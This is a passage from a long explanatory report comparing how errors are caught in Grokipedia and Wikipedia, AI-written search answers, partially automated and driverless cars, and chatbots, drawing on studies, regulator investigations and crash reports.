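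The most detailed evidence of errors comes from people who read their own biographies. Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, counted 32 errors in a 5,600-word article labelled "fact-checked by Grok", and none in Wikipedia's 700-word equivalent. A second Grokipedia article confused Bill Adair, who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, with a baseball player of the same name. DiResta, in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, describes an entry that falsely claimed, citing an inaccurate source, that DiResta's research team had censored 22 million tweets. Savage (2026), in *Grokipedia’s Politicized Hallucinations (About Me)*, found the basic facts accurate but objected to politically slanted falsehoods. People who publish such accounts are not a random sample, so their reports can't be used to estimate an error rate. However, they are the readers best placed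 to find errors, because they can check an article about themselves from memory, while a stranger would have little reason to doubt most of it. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026) cites earlier research in which fluent AI-written text raised readers' confidence even without signs of verification.

xAI has said little in response. CJR could not reach the company for comment. Espinosa Wang (2026), in *Musk declara guerra à Wikipédia e lança rival baseada em IA*, reported that it had published no guidelines for reviewing corrections. During the stoppage, a frequent contributor wrote that someone at xAI had acknowledged the problem but couldn't say when it would end.

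### Both encyclopedias in late 2026

When Grokipedia resumed updates in late September, it had about six million articles. It still has far fewer readers than Wikipedia, but AI systems sometimes cite it, so its errors can appear in their answers. It may also have helped Wikipedia. Mehdizadeh and colleagues describe a study of 1.4 million Wikipedia biographies in which those with a Grokipedia counterpart later attracted more human editing. Despite the complaints, Adair thinks Wikipedia's editors could learn from Grok's ability to find obscure details and add missing context.

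English Wikipedia has restricted AI-written text. IBTimes Singapore's *No AI Writing Allowed* reports that its editors introduced a fast procedure in August 2025 for deleting articles that appear to come from AI. In March 2026 they banned using language models "to generate or rewrite" articles, according to Semafor's *Wikipedia bans use of AI to 'generate or rewrite' articles* (2026). Editors may still use AI to translate and to make light corrections to their own writing, but they must review the results. In June, Wales told the news agency AFP that newer models hallucinate less but that the problem was still "very, very bad" (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*).

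The ban also protects the volunteers who check articles. A language model can produce a long article in seconds, but a volunteer needs minutes or hours to verify it. In IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI*, Ellia Lebleu, a founder of a volunteer group that removes AI-written text, says that invented references have become much rarer, while real references that don't support the text are "extremely commonplace". These are harder to catch, because a volunteer has to read the source, whereas clicking on an invented reference is often enough to expose it. Lebleu also reports that detection software identified roughly a fifth of new submissions as machine-written in late 2025, but only 15 or 16 per cent in early 2026. The fall may mean that the rules are working, or that AI-written text has become harder to detect.

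### The five questions

On both sites, readers decide what to do with an article and do it themselves, but volunteers determine Wikipedia's content and Grok determines Grokipedia's. Footnotes on both sites can help readers catch errors. Wikipedia also has a full edit history, public debates, warning banners and thousands of people who can correct errors, while Grokipedia has a log of suggestions that was wrong for part of 2026.

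A reader can check one claim in a few minutes if the source is online. But the Wikipedia articles sampled by Mehdizadeh and colleagues had 337 citations on average, so at two minutes each, one reader would need about eleven hours to check a whole article. Only a group can do that much checking, and it has to record the results where others will see them.

An error in an article usually doesn't harm readers until they act on it, so they can take as long as they like to check it. The person the article describes may not have that time. Seigenthaler's biography could damage his reputation as soon as one person read it, and he didn't know it existed.

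## Search engines, from lists of links to written answers

For most of their history, search engines answered a query with a ranked list of links. Since 2023, Google and Microsoft have also offered answers written by a language model, and Google shows its version, AI Overviews, above the links on many results pages. Lists and written answers are both resources, because the user still decides what to do with the information. But a written answer replaces work that users do with a list, and that work gives them a chance to notice errors.

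Suppose someone wants to know how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. A list of links might contain a food-safety agency, a recipe blog and a forum thread, each with its web address and a few lines of text. The user has to choose which to open, and decide which to believe if one page says one day and another says four. *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) points out that a list lets people see whether sources agree, and that a publisher's name is a clue to reliability. But comparing pages takes time, and search engines often handle long, complicated queries badly. A written answer might simply be "up to four days". The software has then selected the sources and settled the disagreement between them, and the user may never learn that they disagreed.

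### Trusting the order of the links

Even when a search engine returns a list of links, it ranks them, and people rely on that ranking too. *In Google we trust* (Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, 2007) tracked the eye movements of college students using Google, and secretly changed the order of the results for some of them. The students strongly favoured links near the top, even when their descriptions were less relevant. When the results were worse, the students examined the page more closely but still succeeded less often.

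*Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2007), by much of the same team, reports click counts from an experiment with the same design. The researchers asked 22 students to find ten things, such as the location of New York's tallest mountain. Some saw Google's normal results, some saw the top two swapped, and some saw the whole page in reverse order. None suspected anything. In the swapped group, when the better of the top two links came first, students clicked only that link 15 times and only the other one once. When the better link came second, they clicked only the worse link 10 times and only the better one 7 times.

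The students relied only partly on the order of the results. The average position of the links they clicked was 2.7 on normal pages and 4.0 on reversed pages. It would have been about 8.3 on reversed pages if the students who saw them had picked the same results as those with normal pages.

Keane, O'Brien and Smyth (2008), in *Are People Biased in Their Use of Search Engines?*, found a similar pattern among 30 science students in Dublin who used an imitation of Google. The best result got 70 per cent of first clicks when it was at the top of the page and 10 per cent when it was at the bottom. The worst result got 41 per cent at the top and 2 per cent at the bottom. Other students saw the same results in random order and ranked them much as Google had, so the better links were not hard to recognize.

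Trust in Google may be only part of the explanation. Keane and colleagues noted that people also favour the top of plain text lists. Someone who reads downwards and clicks the first link that looks good enough will mostly click near the top, whatever they think of the ranking.

Later users may have become more careful. *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, by Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski, repeated Pan's experiment with 25 German students in 2016. A link's position still had more influence than its relevance on where the students looked, but relevance had more influence on what they clicked. When the results were shown in reverse order, about half clicked the last link, which Google had ranked first. However, most of these students were taking courses related to library and information science, and they rated the links' relevance themselves after choosing.

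In all these experiments, the better link was still on the page, a few lines down. A written answer doesn't give the user that kind of alternative.

### Choosing a car with a language model

Spatharioti and colleagues compared the two kinds of search in the spring of 2023. They asked 90 people to imagine running a city delivery service that needed a car with as much cargo space as possible for its length. Each person made five choices between two SUVs. One group used a search engine that returned links, while the other used a tool built on the language model GPT-3.5, which wrote an answer without giving sources.

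| | Links | Written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Time per choice | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Searches per choice | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Correct choices, first four pairs | 92% | 95% |
| Correct choices, fifth pair | 93% | 47% |
| Rating of the experience, out of 5 | 3.10 | 4.41 |

The small difference on the first four pairs could easily be chance. The researchers had picked the fifth pair because the model tended to get one of the cars, the Toyota 4Runner, wrong. It often gave the cargo space with the rear seats up, although the task specified seats folded down. This made the roomier car look smaller.

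Of the 51 people with written answers, 27 got a wrong answer about the fifth pair, and all 27 chose the wrong car. None went back to ask about the suspicious measurement. The other 24 got a correct answer, so they had no error to spot, and they chose correctly. They included all 11 people who made four or more searches, probably because these people asked for one measurement at a time, which the model handled better.

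The two groups rated their results as similarly reliable, so the people who had been misled apparently didn't know it. They also enjoyed the search more. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review that includes this experiment, warns against treating satisfaction as a sign that people are relying on a product appropriately.

The experiment can't show how often written answers mislead people in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately chose a difficult fifth pair. But its figures allow a rough estimate of the trade-off. If one choice in ten is as difficult as that pair, and both kinds of search do equally well on the rest, written answers would cause about one extra wrong choice in 22 and save about 39 minutes over those 22 choices. Most people would accept that trade-off when choosing a restaurant, but not when buying a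 car.

In a second experiment, 120 people used written answers from GPT-3, an older model. The researchers could see the probability it had assigned to each number. Some participants saw no colours, some saw numbers with a probability of 50 per cent or less in red, and others also saw the more probable numbers in green. On the difficult pair, 26 per cent chose correctly without colours, 53 per cent with red alone and 58 per cent with both.

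The colours worked mainly by prompting people to search again. Among those who began by asking for the full comparison, only 2 of 19 people without colours asked a useful follow-up question, whether the first answer was right or wrong. With colours, 5 of 24 did so after a right answer and 15 of 31 after a wrong one. However, the researchers had set up the task so that the model was likely to have rated the wrong numbers as improbable. The method colours a wrong number green if the model rates it as probable.

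Both models are now old, and later research found no loss of accuracy on average. NIM, a German market-research institute, describes an experiment in which 1,503 Americans chose a smartphone or a theme park using either ChatGPT or Google, and could also visit other websites. The ChatGPT users visited fewer sites and chose no worse, according to *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026). This fits the results for the first four pairs of cars, but an average can hide what happens on the questions the model gets wrong.

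### Few people open the sources

Unlike the tool in the car experiment, AI Overviews usually come with links. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) measured how often people click them, using the browsing records of 900 US adults from March 2025. Of their 68,879 Google searches, 18 per cent produced an AI summary. People clicked a link inside the summary on 1 per cent of visits to these pages. They clicked an ordinary result on 8 per cent of visits, compared with 15 per cent when there was no summary. They ended their browsing session on 26 per cent of pages with a summary, compared with 16 per cent of pages without one.

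The summaries probably didn't cause all of these differences, because the two sets of searches weren't alike. Google produced a summary for 60 per cent of searches that began with a question word such as "who" or "why", but for only 8 per cent of searches of one or two words. A person who types just a company's name often wants its website and would click through with or without a summary.

This doesn't affect the figure of 1 per cent, which is higher than the 0.29 per cent of Wikipedia page views that led to a click on a reference. Not clicking is also often harmless, since few people need to verify the running time of a film. But someone who finds an error in an AI Overview can't correct it for later readers the way they could on Wikipedia.

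Even when checking is easy, people don't always check the answers that are wrong. Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that answered half of them wrongly. Participants could look at any other source, and a browser extension recorded what they visited. Many still accepted wrong answers. Some people checked every time and others never did, and whether they checked depended more on their existing attitudes, such as how much they trusted chatbots, than on the answer itself.

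Participants who consulted a second AI product tended to be more accurate, while those who used ordinary web search did not. The questions may partly explain this. One asked which individual man-eating animal had killed the most people. The right answer was the Champawat tigress, but the chatbot answered the *Anopheles* mosquito. Someone skimming web pages about deadly animals could easily think they confirmed the chatbot's answer.

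### What counts as an error

Published error rates for AI search range from 9 per cent to more than 60 per cent, largely because the studies count different things.

The European Broadcasting Union (2025), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested AI assistants' answers to questions about the news. According to the German broadcaster DW, media organizations from 18 countries asked four assistants common questions, such as whether Donald Trump could run for a third term. Journalists rated about 3,000 answers without knowing which assistant had produced them, and found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports that 81 per cent of answers had a problem when minor ones were counted.

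The 45 per cent includes answers with faults other than inaccuracy. Only 20 per cent of all answers had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information. Another 25 per cent had other faults, most often missing, misleading or incorrect sourcing. Sourcing problems affected 31 per cent of all answers, including some that were also inaccurate.

Google's Gemini raised the average considerably. In the full report, the EBU and BBC found significant sourcing problems in 72 per cent of Gemini's answers and in fewer than 25 per cent of each other assistant's. If all four gave the same number of answers, the other three averaged about 17 per cent. The assistants had also improved in the BBC's own tests, where the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51 per cent in a study published in February 2025 to 37 per cent.

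The Independent's *AI tools are making ‘repeated factual errors’, major new research warns* reports that the British consumer organization Which? asked six AI tools, including AI Overviews, 40 questions about money, law, health, travel and consumer rights. Its experts rated the answers for accuracy, usefulness and ethical responsibility, so an answer could get a poor rating even if every sentence in it was true. They found repeated factual errors in all six tools, along with incomplete advice, reliance on old forum threads, and recommendations of paid services where free ones existed. Which? also surveyed 4,189 UK adults and found that about half had a "great" or "reasonable" amount of trust in AI search, rising to two-thirds among frequent users. Microsoft and OpenAI both replied that users could follow the links and check the answers themselves.

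The highest error rate comes from a test of sourcing alone. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight AI search tools an excerpt from a news article and asked for its headline, publisher, date and web address. Fortune (2025) reported that more than 60 per cent of the answers were wrong, with error rates ranging from 37 per cent for Perplexity to 94 per cent for Grok 3. A tool that fails this test might still answer a question about the news correctly, but its users would have trouble tracing the answer to its source.

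The most recent measurements of AI Overviews are from the AI start-up Oumi, which analysed 4,326 Google searches on behalf of the *New York Times*. The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) reports that 85 per cent of the answers were accurate in October 2025, when Google used Gemini 2 for the most complex questions, and 91 per cent in February 2026, after it switched to Gemini 3. Google has since released better models, beginning with Gemini 3.5 in May, so the error rate may well be lower now.

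Google replied that the study had "serious holes". According to TechRepublic's *Google AI Overviews*, Google objected that Oumi had used a set of test questions from OpenAI that contained mistakes. If the answer key is sometimes wrong, the test will mark some good answers as errors. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* calculates that at Google's scale, a 9 per cent error rate means millions of wrong answers an hour. It also points out that the test didn't compare AI Overviews with ordinary search, so the results can't show whether people would have done better with the links.

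### How a citation can fail

A citation may be missing, lead to a page about something else, or lead to a relevant page that doesn't support the sentence. For example, an answer might give four days as the storage time for cooked rice and link to a page that gives that time for cooked chicken. This last fault is the hardest to catch, as it is on Wikipedia, because the user has to read the page.

A cited page can support a sentence in the answer and still be a poor source. Facebook was the second most cited site in Oumi's test, and Reddit was the fourth. The answer may also attribute a false claim to a respected publisher, which makes readers more likely to believe the claim and can damage the publisher's reputation.

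Oumi checked whether the linked pages fully supported the correct answers. The pages did not fully support 37 per cent of them in October and 56 per cent in February. The following breakdown combines these figures with the accuracy rates.

| Per 100 answers | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with full support from the links | 54 | 40 |
| Correct, without full support from the links | 31 | 51 |
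| Wrong | 15 | 9 |

The answers became more accurate, but fewer of them were both correct and easy to confirm. Failing to find a claim in the linked pages also became weaker evidence that the claim was wrong. Even if every wrong answer in February lacked full support, about 85 per cent of the answers without full support were correct, so a user who didn't find the claim would have needed to search again to learn whether it was true.

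### The five questions

| | List of links | Written answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The search engine sets the order, and the user chooses what to read and believe | The software chooses the sources and what to take from them, and the user chooses what to do with the answer |
| Who acts? | The user | The user |
| What would reveal an error? | Pages that disagree, or a publisher the user doesn't trust | An implausible detail, or a linked page that contradicts the answer |
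| What does a check cost? | Opening another link | Opening the links and finding the relevant passages, or searching again |
| How long before harm? | Until the user acts on the information | The same, but users may act sooner because they get an answer faster |

The main advantage of written answers is speed, and checking them reduces it. In the car experiment, written answers saved 1.8 minutes per choice, and opening two or three sources to confirm an answer could easily take that long. Checking therefore makes most sense when a mistake would have serious consequences, but the time available for it varies widely. Someone buying an SUV will probably see the cargo space at the dealer's before paying, while someone who looks up the dose of a medicine may take it a minute later.

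## Driver assistance and driverless cars

A driver supervising a car that steers itself may have only a few seconds to catch an error, whereas someone who looks something up can usually take as long as they like to check the answer. Most self-steering cars on sale use partial automation, which leaves the driver to notice the car's mistakes. In driverless taxis, nobody in the car checks for errors.

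SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving systems into six levels.

| Level | Who steers and controls the speed | Who must watch the road | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Lane-departure warning |
| 1 | Driver, with help on either steering or speed | Driver | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | Car | Driver, throughout | Ford BlueCruise |
| 3 | Car, in limited conditions | Car, but the driver must take over on request | Mercedes Drive Pilot |
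| 4 | Car, in limited areas or conditions | Car | Waymo's taxis |
| 5 | Car, wherever a person could drive | Car | None on sale |

The levels describe how the car and the driver divide the work, so a higher level doesn't always mean a more capable car. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, handles city streets as well as motorways, but it is Level 2 because the driver has to supervise it throughout. Drive Pilot is Level 3, although it is permitted only on certain roads in California and Nevada. According to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, Drive Pilot was the only system above Level 2 that US consumers could get.

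At Level 2, the driver must catch the system's errors. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) states that the driver is responsible for "detecting hazards and automation failures" and for taking over.

### From a dazzled camera to a late takeover

Suppose a Tesla with FSD on is travelling at 70 mph towards a low sun, and the traffic ahead has stopped. FSD relies entirely on cameras to detect objects. Glare hides the last stopped car from the cameras, so the software detects nothing to brake for and holds its speed, and the ride feels no different to the driver.

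Tesla's second safeguard for this situation is software called the degradation detection system, which should detect when camera visibility is poor and alert the driver. If it doesn't, or does so too late, the driver gets no sign of the problem until just before the crash.

The driver then has to look up, understand what is happening and brake. In a simulator experiment by Horrey and Wickens, which the NTSB cites, drivers who had looked away for more than 1.6 seconds took two seconds on average to respond to a hazard. At 70 mph, a car covers about 205 feet in those two seconds. Hard braking on a dry road takes roughly another 235 feet. The driver therefore needs about 440 feet to stop, or 4.3 seconds of travel at 70 mph, but an alert one second before impact leaves 103 feet.

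A driver who was watching the road might have seen the stopped traffic without any alert. But the sun can dazzle the driver too, in which case the car and the driver checking it fail for the same reason. Even a driver who sees the traffic clearly must decide whether to brake or wait for the car, which normally brakes by itself. The car travels another 103 feet for each second the driver waits.

### The investigation of Full Self-Driving

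The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the United States, is investigating this type of failure. It opened the investigation in October 2024 over four crashes. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a more advanced stage that can lead to a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) puts the number of vehicles under investigation at about 3.2 million and lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, along with six more recent incidents for study.

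In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's FSD did not detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla began moving its cars from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021 and introduced the degradation detection system as part of that change. It reported the fatal crash of November 2023 on 27 June 2024 and started work on an update to the system the next day. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. According to NHTSA, Tesla also said in April 2025 that a new way of processing camera data, "direct photon-counting", eliminated the problem with glare. NHTSA still has concerns about both the original system and the updated one.

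Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles don't give a failure rate, because nobody outside Tesla knows how far those vehicles drove in glare or fog with FSD on. Tesla also told NHTSA that limitations in its data prevented it from consistently identifying all such crashes, which NHTSA believes may have led to under-reporting.

In July NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) suggests that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD was impaired, or that it was up to them to intervene. NHTSA asked for everything connected with a Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", and asked why Tesla changed the degraded-performance alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024. A quieter alert is less annoying when it is unnecessary, but a driver looking elsewhere can more easily miss it, as the officers of the *Royal Majesty* missed the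 small letters on their GPS receiver.

The analysis was still under way on 6 August, when NHTSA gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the requests (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026).

### Drivers learn what the monitor measures

Carmakers know that drivers stop watching, so Level 2 cars monitor their drivers. Older systems sense whether someone is turning the steering wheel slightly, and newer ones use a camera to follow the driver's eyes. Both measure signs of attention, which drivers can learn to produce without paying much attention.

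The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organization that US car insurers fund, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied 14 people who had never used partial automation. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes how they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. The car's Autopilot, an older Level 2 system than FSD, checked for attention only through the steering wheel. If it detected no hands on the wheel, it showed a reminder, then gave louder and more insistent alerts. Finally, it slowed the car to a stop and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

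Over about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers triggered 3,858 warnings, roughly one every three miles. In about half the cases, they had at least one hand on the wheel but weren't moving it enough. They usually responded within about three seconds, and only 72 warnings escalated.

Between the first and fourth weeks, reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26 per cent while escalations fell by 64 per cent. Drivers also looked away and took both hands off the wheel more often around the time of the reminders, and they let go of the wheel again sooner after each one. A company that counted only escalations might wrongly conclude that its customers had become more attentive. With 14 drivers the exact percentages don't mean much, and one person accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, but the drivers clearly learned what would silence the reminder.

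In the other month-long study, 29 people drove a Volvo with a system called Pilot Assist. They ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with the system on than with it off. Two of the three groups became more distracted in the second half of the month, while the third was distracted more than 30 per cent of the time from the start. The groups had different software versions, and the researchers recruited the last group differently, so the results don't show whether better reminders helped. Drivers may also switch on Pilot Assist when the road is easy, which is when they would be most tempted to do other things even without it.

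A car can also keep its driver involved by sharing the steering. Nissan's ProPILOT Assist keeps working while the driver adjusts the car's position in the lane. Tesla's Autopilot switches its steering off when the driver does this, and Cadillac's Super Cruise suspends it until the driver has finished. IIHS has found that drivers stay more engaged when they can steer without switching the system off. A likely reason is that they don't have to turn it back on after each small correction.

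### Two drivers whom the monitor rated attentive

Eye-tracking cameras are harder to fool than steering sensors, but two fatal crashes in early 2024 exposed weaknesses in the ones Ford uses. In both, a Mustang Mach-E in hands-free BlueCruise mode hit a stationary car at more than 70 mph at night, and neither the driver nor the Mach-E braked.

The first crash happened in San Antonio, Texas, on 24 February and killed the driver of the stationary car. The road was straight and lit, and the stopped car would have been in view for about 12 seconds. The Ford's driver was following directions on the central screen to a charging station. In the last five seconds he looked at the screen for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds and at the road for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The monitor classified him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence.

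The reason was that Ford's system defined distraction as looking away continuously for more than five seconds, and a glance at the road of just 0.2 seconds could reset the count. A driver could look away for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2, and keep repeating this without triggering an alert, despite looking elsewhere 96 per cent of the time. The driver in San Antonio received alerts 29 and 8 seconds before impact, so the system did detect his longer glances away from the road. The NTSB estimated that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before the crash.

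Above 65 mph, BlueCruise's cruise control also did not slow down for vehicles that its sensors had never registered as moving. Ford designed it this way because sensors are more likely to mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car at long range, and unnecessary braking can also cause a crash. Drivers were unlikely to know about this limit, which the owner's manual did not specifically mention. But the NTSB found that the driver understood in general what BlueCruise could and couldn't do, and still stopped watching. The students in Skitka's flight simulator likewise knew that their aid made mistakes.

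The second crash, in Philadelphia on 3 March, killed two people. The driver was doing about 72 mph in a work zone with a limit of 45, and the NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at roughly twice the legal limit or more. The monitor recorded her as looking through the windshield for the last five seconds. A still image from its camera showed her holding something that looked like a phone near the top of the steering wheel.

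Investigators put a man in the same position in an identical car and had him look at a phone held between him and the windshield. Each time, the monitor classified his gaze as "Front Windshield". Its camera, mounted on the steering column and facing him, could detect the direction of his eyes but could not detect the phone. In the crash, the car's sensors first registered the other car as stationary 0.4 seconds before impact, from 49 feet away.

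The NTSB named the drivers' overreliance among the causes of both crashes, along with alcohol in Philadelphia, but it also criticized Ford's design. It recommended monitors that add up short distractions over a longer period and distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone. It also wanted Ford to require automatic emergency braking whenever BlueCruise is on, since drivers could switch off the braking. The European Union has required distraction warnings in all new cars since July 2026, whereas the United States still had no performance standard for driver monitors when the NTSB reported in March.

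Investigators may not hear of such crashes quickly. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when its staff saw the driver's post on an online forum.

### What the names promise

Drivers also form expectations before they switch a system on. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) reports a survey of regular users of three Level 2 systems, with about 200 users of each. Of the Super Cruise users, 53 per cent were comfortable treating their car as self-driving, compared with 42 per cent of Autopilot users and 12 per cent of ProPILOT Assist users.

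IIHS suggested that the names and advertising had contributed. "Autopilot" recalls an airliner, while "Assist" implies that the driver is in charge. But the survey can't separate the effect of the name from that of everything else about the product. Super Cruise has a less suggestive name than Autopilot and still had the highest share, probably in part because it lets drivers take their hands off the wheel and its commercials showed them clapping along to a song. The users also differed, with Super Cruise users mostly over 50 and mostly men, and ProPILOT users more evenly mixed.

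About 40 per cent of the Autopilot and Super Cruise users said that their system had at some point switched off and would not restart, a safeguard called a lockout, although some of them were confusing it with a brief suspension. Most respondents said that lockouts would make them feel safer once they knew the purpose.

Tesla's manuals tell FSD drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and stay attentive. Some of its publicity implies otherwise, and in a July letter NHTSA asked the company to account for 15 statements. One was a Tesla post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, a driver asked whether it was all right to text while using FSD, and Elon Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". A third promoted a video of someone making espresso at the wheel. Tesla's website says that FSD "Drives for You" and mentions the need for supervision in a footnote.

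NHTSA had raised a similar concern in 2025 about a function that would suggest FSD to drivers who seemed drowsy. Tanya Topka, who directs the agency's defects office, wrote to Tesla that this could encourage overreliance by recommending the system when the driver might be unable to supervise it.

A 2022 California law in effect bars Tesla from marketing its cars as fully self-driving, according to Land Line. In a separate case begun the same year, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". Tesla argued that it had always told drivers to supervise the car, and that the department had known about the names for years without objecting. In December 2025 the department adopted a judge's finding that "Autopilot" was misleading and threatened to suspend Tesla's sales licence for 30 days. Tesla responded that no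 customer had come forward to complain. It then stopped using the name in its California marketing, and in February 2026 the department dropped the suspension.

The lack of complaints is weak evidence that the name did no harm. People who overestimate a system usually don't realize it, and those who arrive safely have nothing to complain about.

### When the driver overrides the car

Drivers can also cause a crash by intervening. *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, July 2026) reported on such a case, which NHTSA was also investigating. If the driver overrode FSD, the crash isn't evidence that FSD failed to detect something, but the override alone doesn't establish the cause. A driver may override a system because it is making a mistake, press the wrong pedal, or misunderstand which functions remain on.

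In August 2025, a Miami jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible for a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida, and the driver 67 per cent responsible. The Tesla, with Autopilot on, had run through a junction and hit a parked car, killing one person standing beside it and badly injuring another. The driver had dropped his phone and was reaching for it with his foot on the accelerator. Tesla argued that he alone was to blame, because pressing the accelerator had overridden the car's control of its speed. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages, and Tesla said it would appeal.

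The jury could blame Autopilot's design without deciding whether the system had worked as designed. NHTSA had found in an earlier investigation that in certain circumstances Autopilot's controls and warnings were "insufficient" for a system that needs constant supervision. Tesla recalled all vehicles with Autopilot in 2023, and NHTSA then opened an inquiry into whether the remedy worked.

These cases also complicate crash counts. In its July letter, NHTSA counts a crash if FSD was on at any time from 15 seconds before the crash until it ended. This stops a company from excluding crashes in which the system hands over control just before impact, but it also includes some in which the driver had already taken over. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, reported three deadly crashes in November and noted that redactions in the federal records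 limit what the public can learn. Without the details, a reader can't tell which of these crashes the system caused, which it failed to prevent and which the driver caused by overriding it.

### Does partial automation prevent crashes?

A system that makes drivers less attentive could still prevent more crashes than it causes. Two senior people at IIHS gave different accounts of the safety benefit in 2026. Jessica Jermakian, its head of vehicle research, said of adaptive cruise control combined with lane centring, "We don't see a benefit from that type of technology", and added that people are more likely to be distracted when using it (Motor1, *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work*). In July the institute's president, David Harkey, told the Washington radio station WTOP (2026) that partial automation systems "can also have a positive safety benefit", although he too worried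 about distraction.

The two statements may be compatible, since Jermakian was describing crash data and Harkey was describing what the systems could do. Jermakian's statement is better evidence about cars already on the road.

The benefit of automatic emergency braking is much clearer. Motor1 reports that front crash prevention, which includes it, has cut front-to-rear collisions by 50 per cent. Emergency braking acts when the driver has missed something, whereas Level 2 relies on the driver to catch the car's errors, and people are worse at checking than machines are. If a Level 2 car made one dangerous error every 10,000 miles, a driver averaging 40 mph would have to watch for 250 hours to catch one. If the car were ten times as reliable, it would take 2,500 hours, and fewer drivers would still be paying attention.

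### Cars with nobody to check them

Waymo's driverless taxis are at Level 4, so the passenger has no duty to watch the road. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger of the IIHS reported in *Rise of the machines* (July 2026) that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than people driving in the same areas and years. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 per cent less often and were hit from behind 40 per cent less often.

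The main difficulty was that companies must report even trivial bumps involving driverless cars, while human drivers often don't report theirs. The researchers therefore read the description of each driverless crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. Those judgments could be wrong in either direction. But people sometimes fail to report crashes that they should, so the human figures omit those crashes, which would make Waymo's advantage look smaller than it is.

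The human figures include drunk and exhausted drivers, and old cars without emergency braking. A sober, attentive person in a new car would be a harder standard to beat. The result also applies only to the Waymo cars in the study, and it does not show whether they are safer than Level 2 cars. Crash figures for a Level 2 car measure the car and its driver together, often on motorways, and leave out every error that the driver caught in time. Harkey was more cautious than his colleagues were in their paper that same month. He told WTOP that there was still too little data for broad conclusions about driverless cars.

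Some Level 4 cars have no controls for a passenger to take over. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with a few of its Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) opened an audit the same day of how Tesla certified that the car meets federal safety standards, including which standards Tesla treated as inapplicable.

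Driverless cars have no driver to notice errors, so other people have to report them. In September, someone petitioned NHTSA to investigate Tesla's robotaxis for speeding in active school zones and sent links to three videos. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records no crashes or injuries, and in October the agency was still deciding whether to grant the petition. A passenger who noticed the speed limit could also have reported the speeding but could not have braked.

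### The five questions

| | Level 2 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The car makes the moment-to-moment choices, and the driver decides whether to let it continue | The car, once the passenger has named a destination |
| Who acts? | The car, until the driver takes over | The car |
| What would reveal an error? | The view of the road, if the driver is looking, or an alert, if the car detects its own failure | The car's own sensors and, after the event, crash reports, company data and other people's videos |
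| What does a check cost? | Attention for the whole journey | Little for a passenger, who can't do much with the result, but a great deal for researchers, who need data from millions of miles |
| How long before harm? | Often a few seconds | Often a few seconds, which the passenger can't use |

A driver can check a Level 2 car with a glance, but has to keep glancing for as long as the car is moving. At Level 4, the company and the regulator check the cars for all passengers, much as Wikipedia's patrollers check its articles for readers. When they find a fault, one software update can correct it in every car. Until that update, every car with the software has the fault, which puts pedestrians and other drivers at risk too, though they never chose to rely on the software.

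## Chatbots that give wrong answers

Someone who reads a chatbot's answer may see no reason to look for an error, whereas a driver supervising a car can see the road. Chatbots are tools, like AI search, and differ from it mainly in how people use them. A user can ask a chatbot for advice, dispute it and ask again, often without seeing a source.

### Why a false answer looks like a true one

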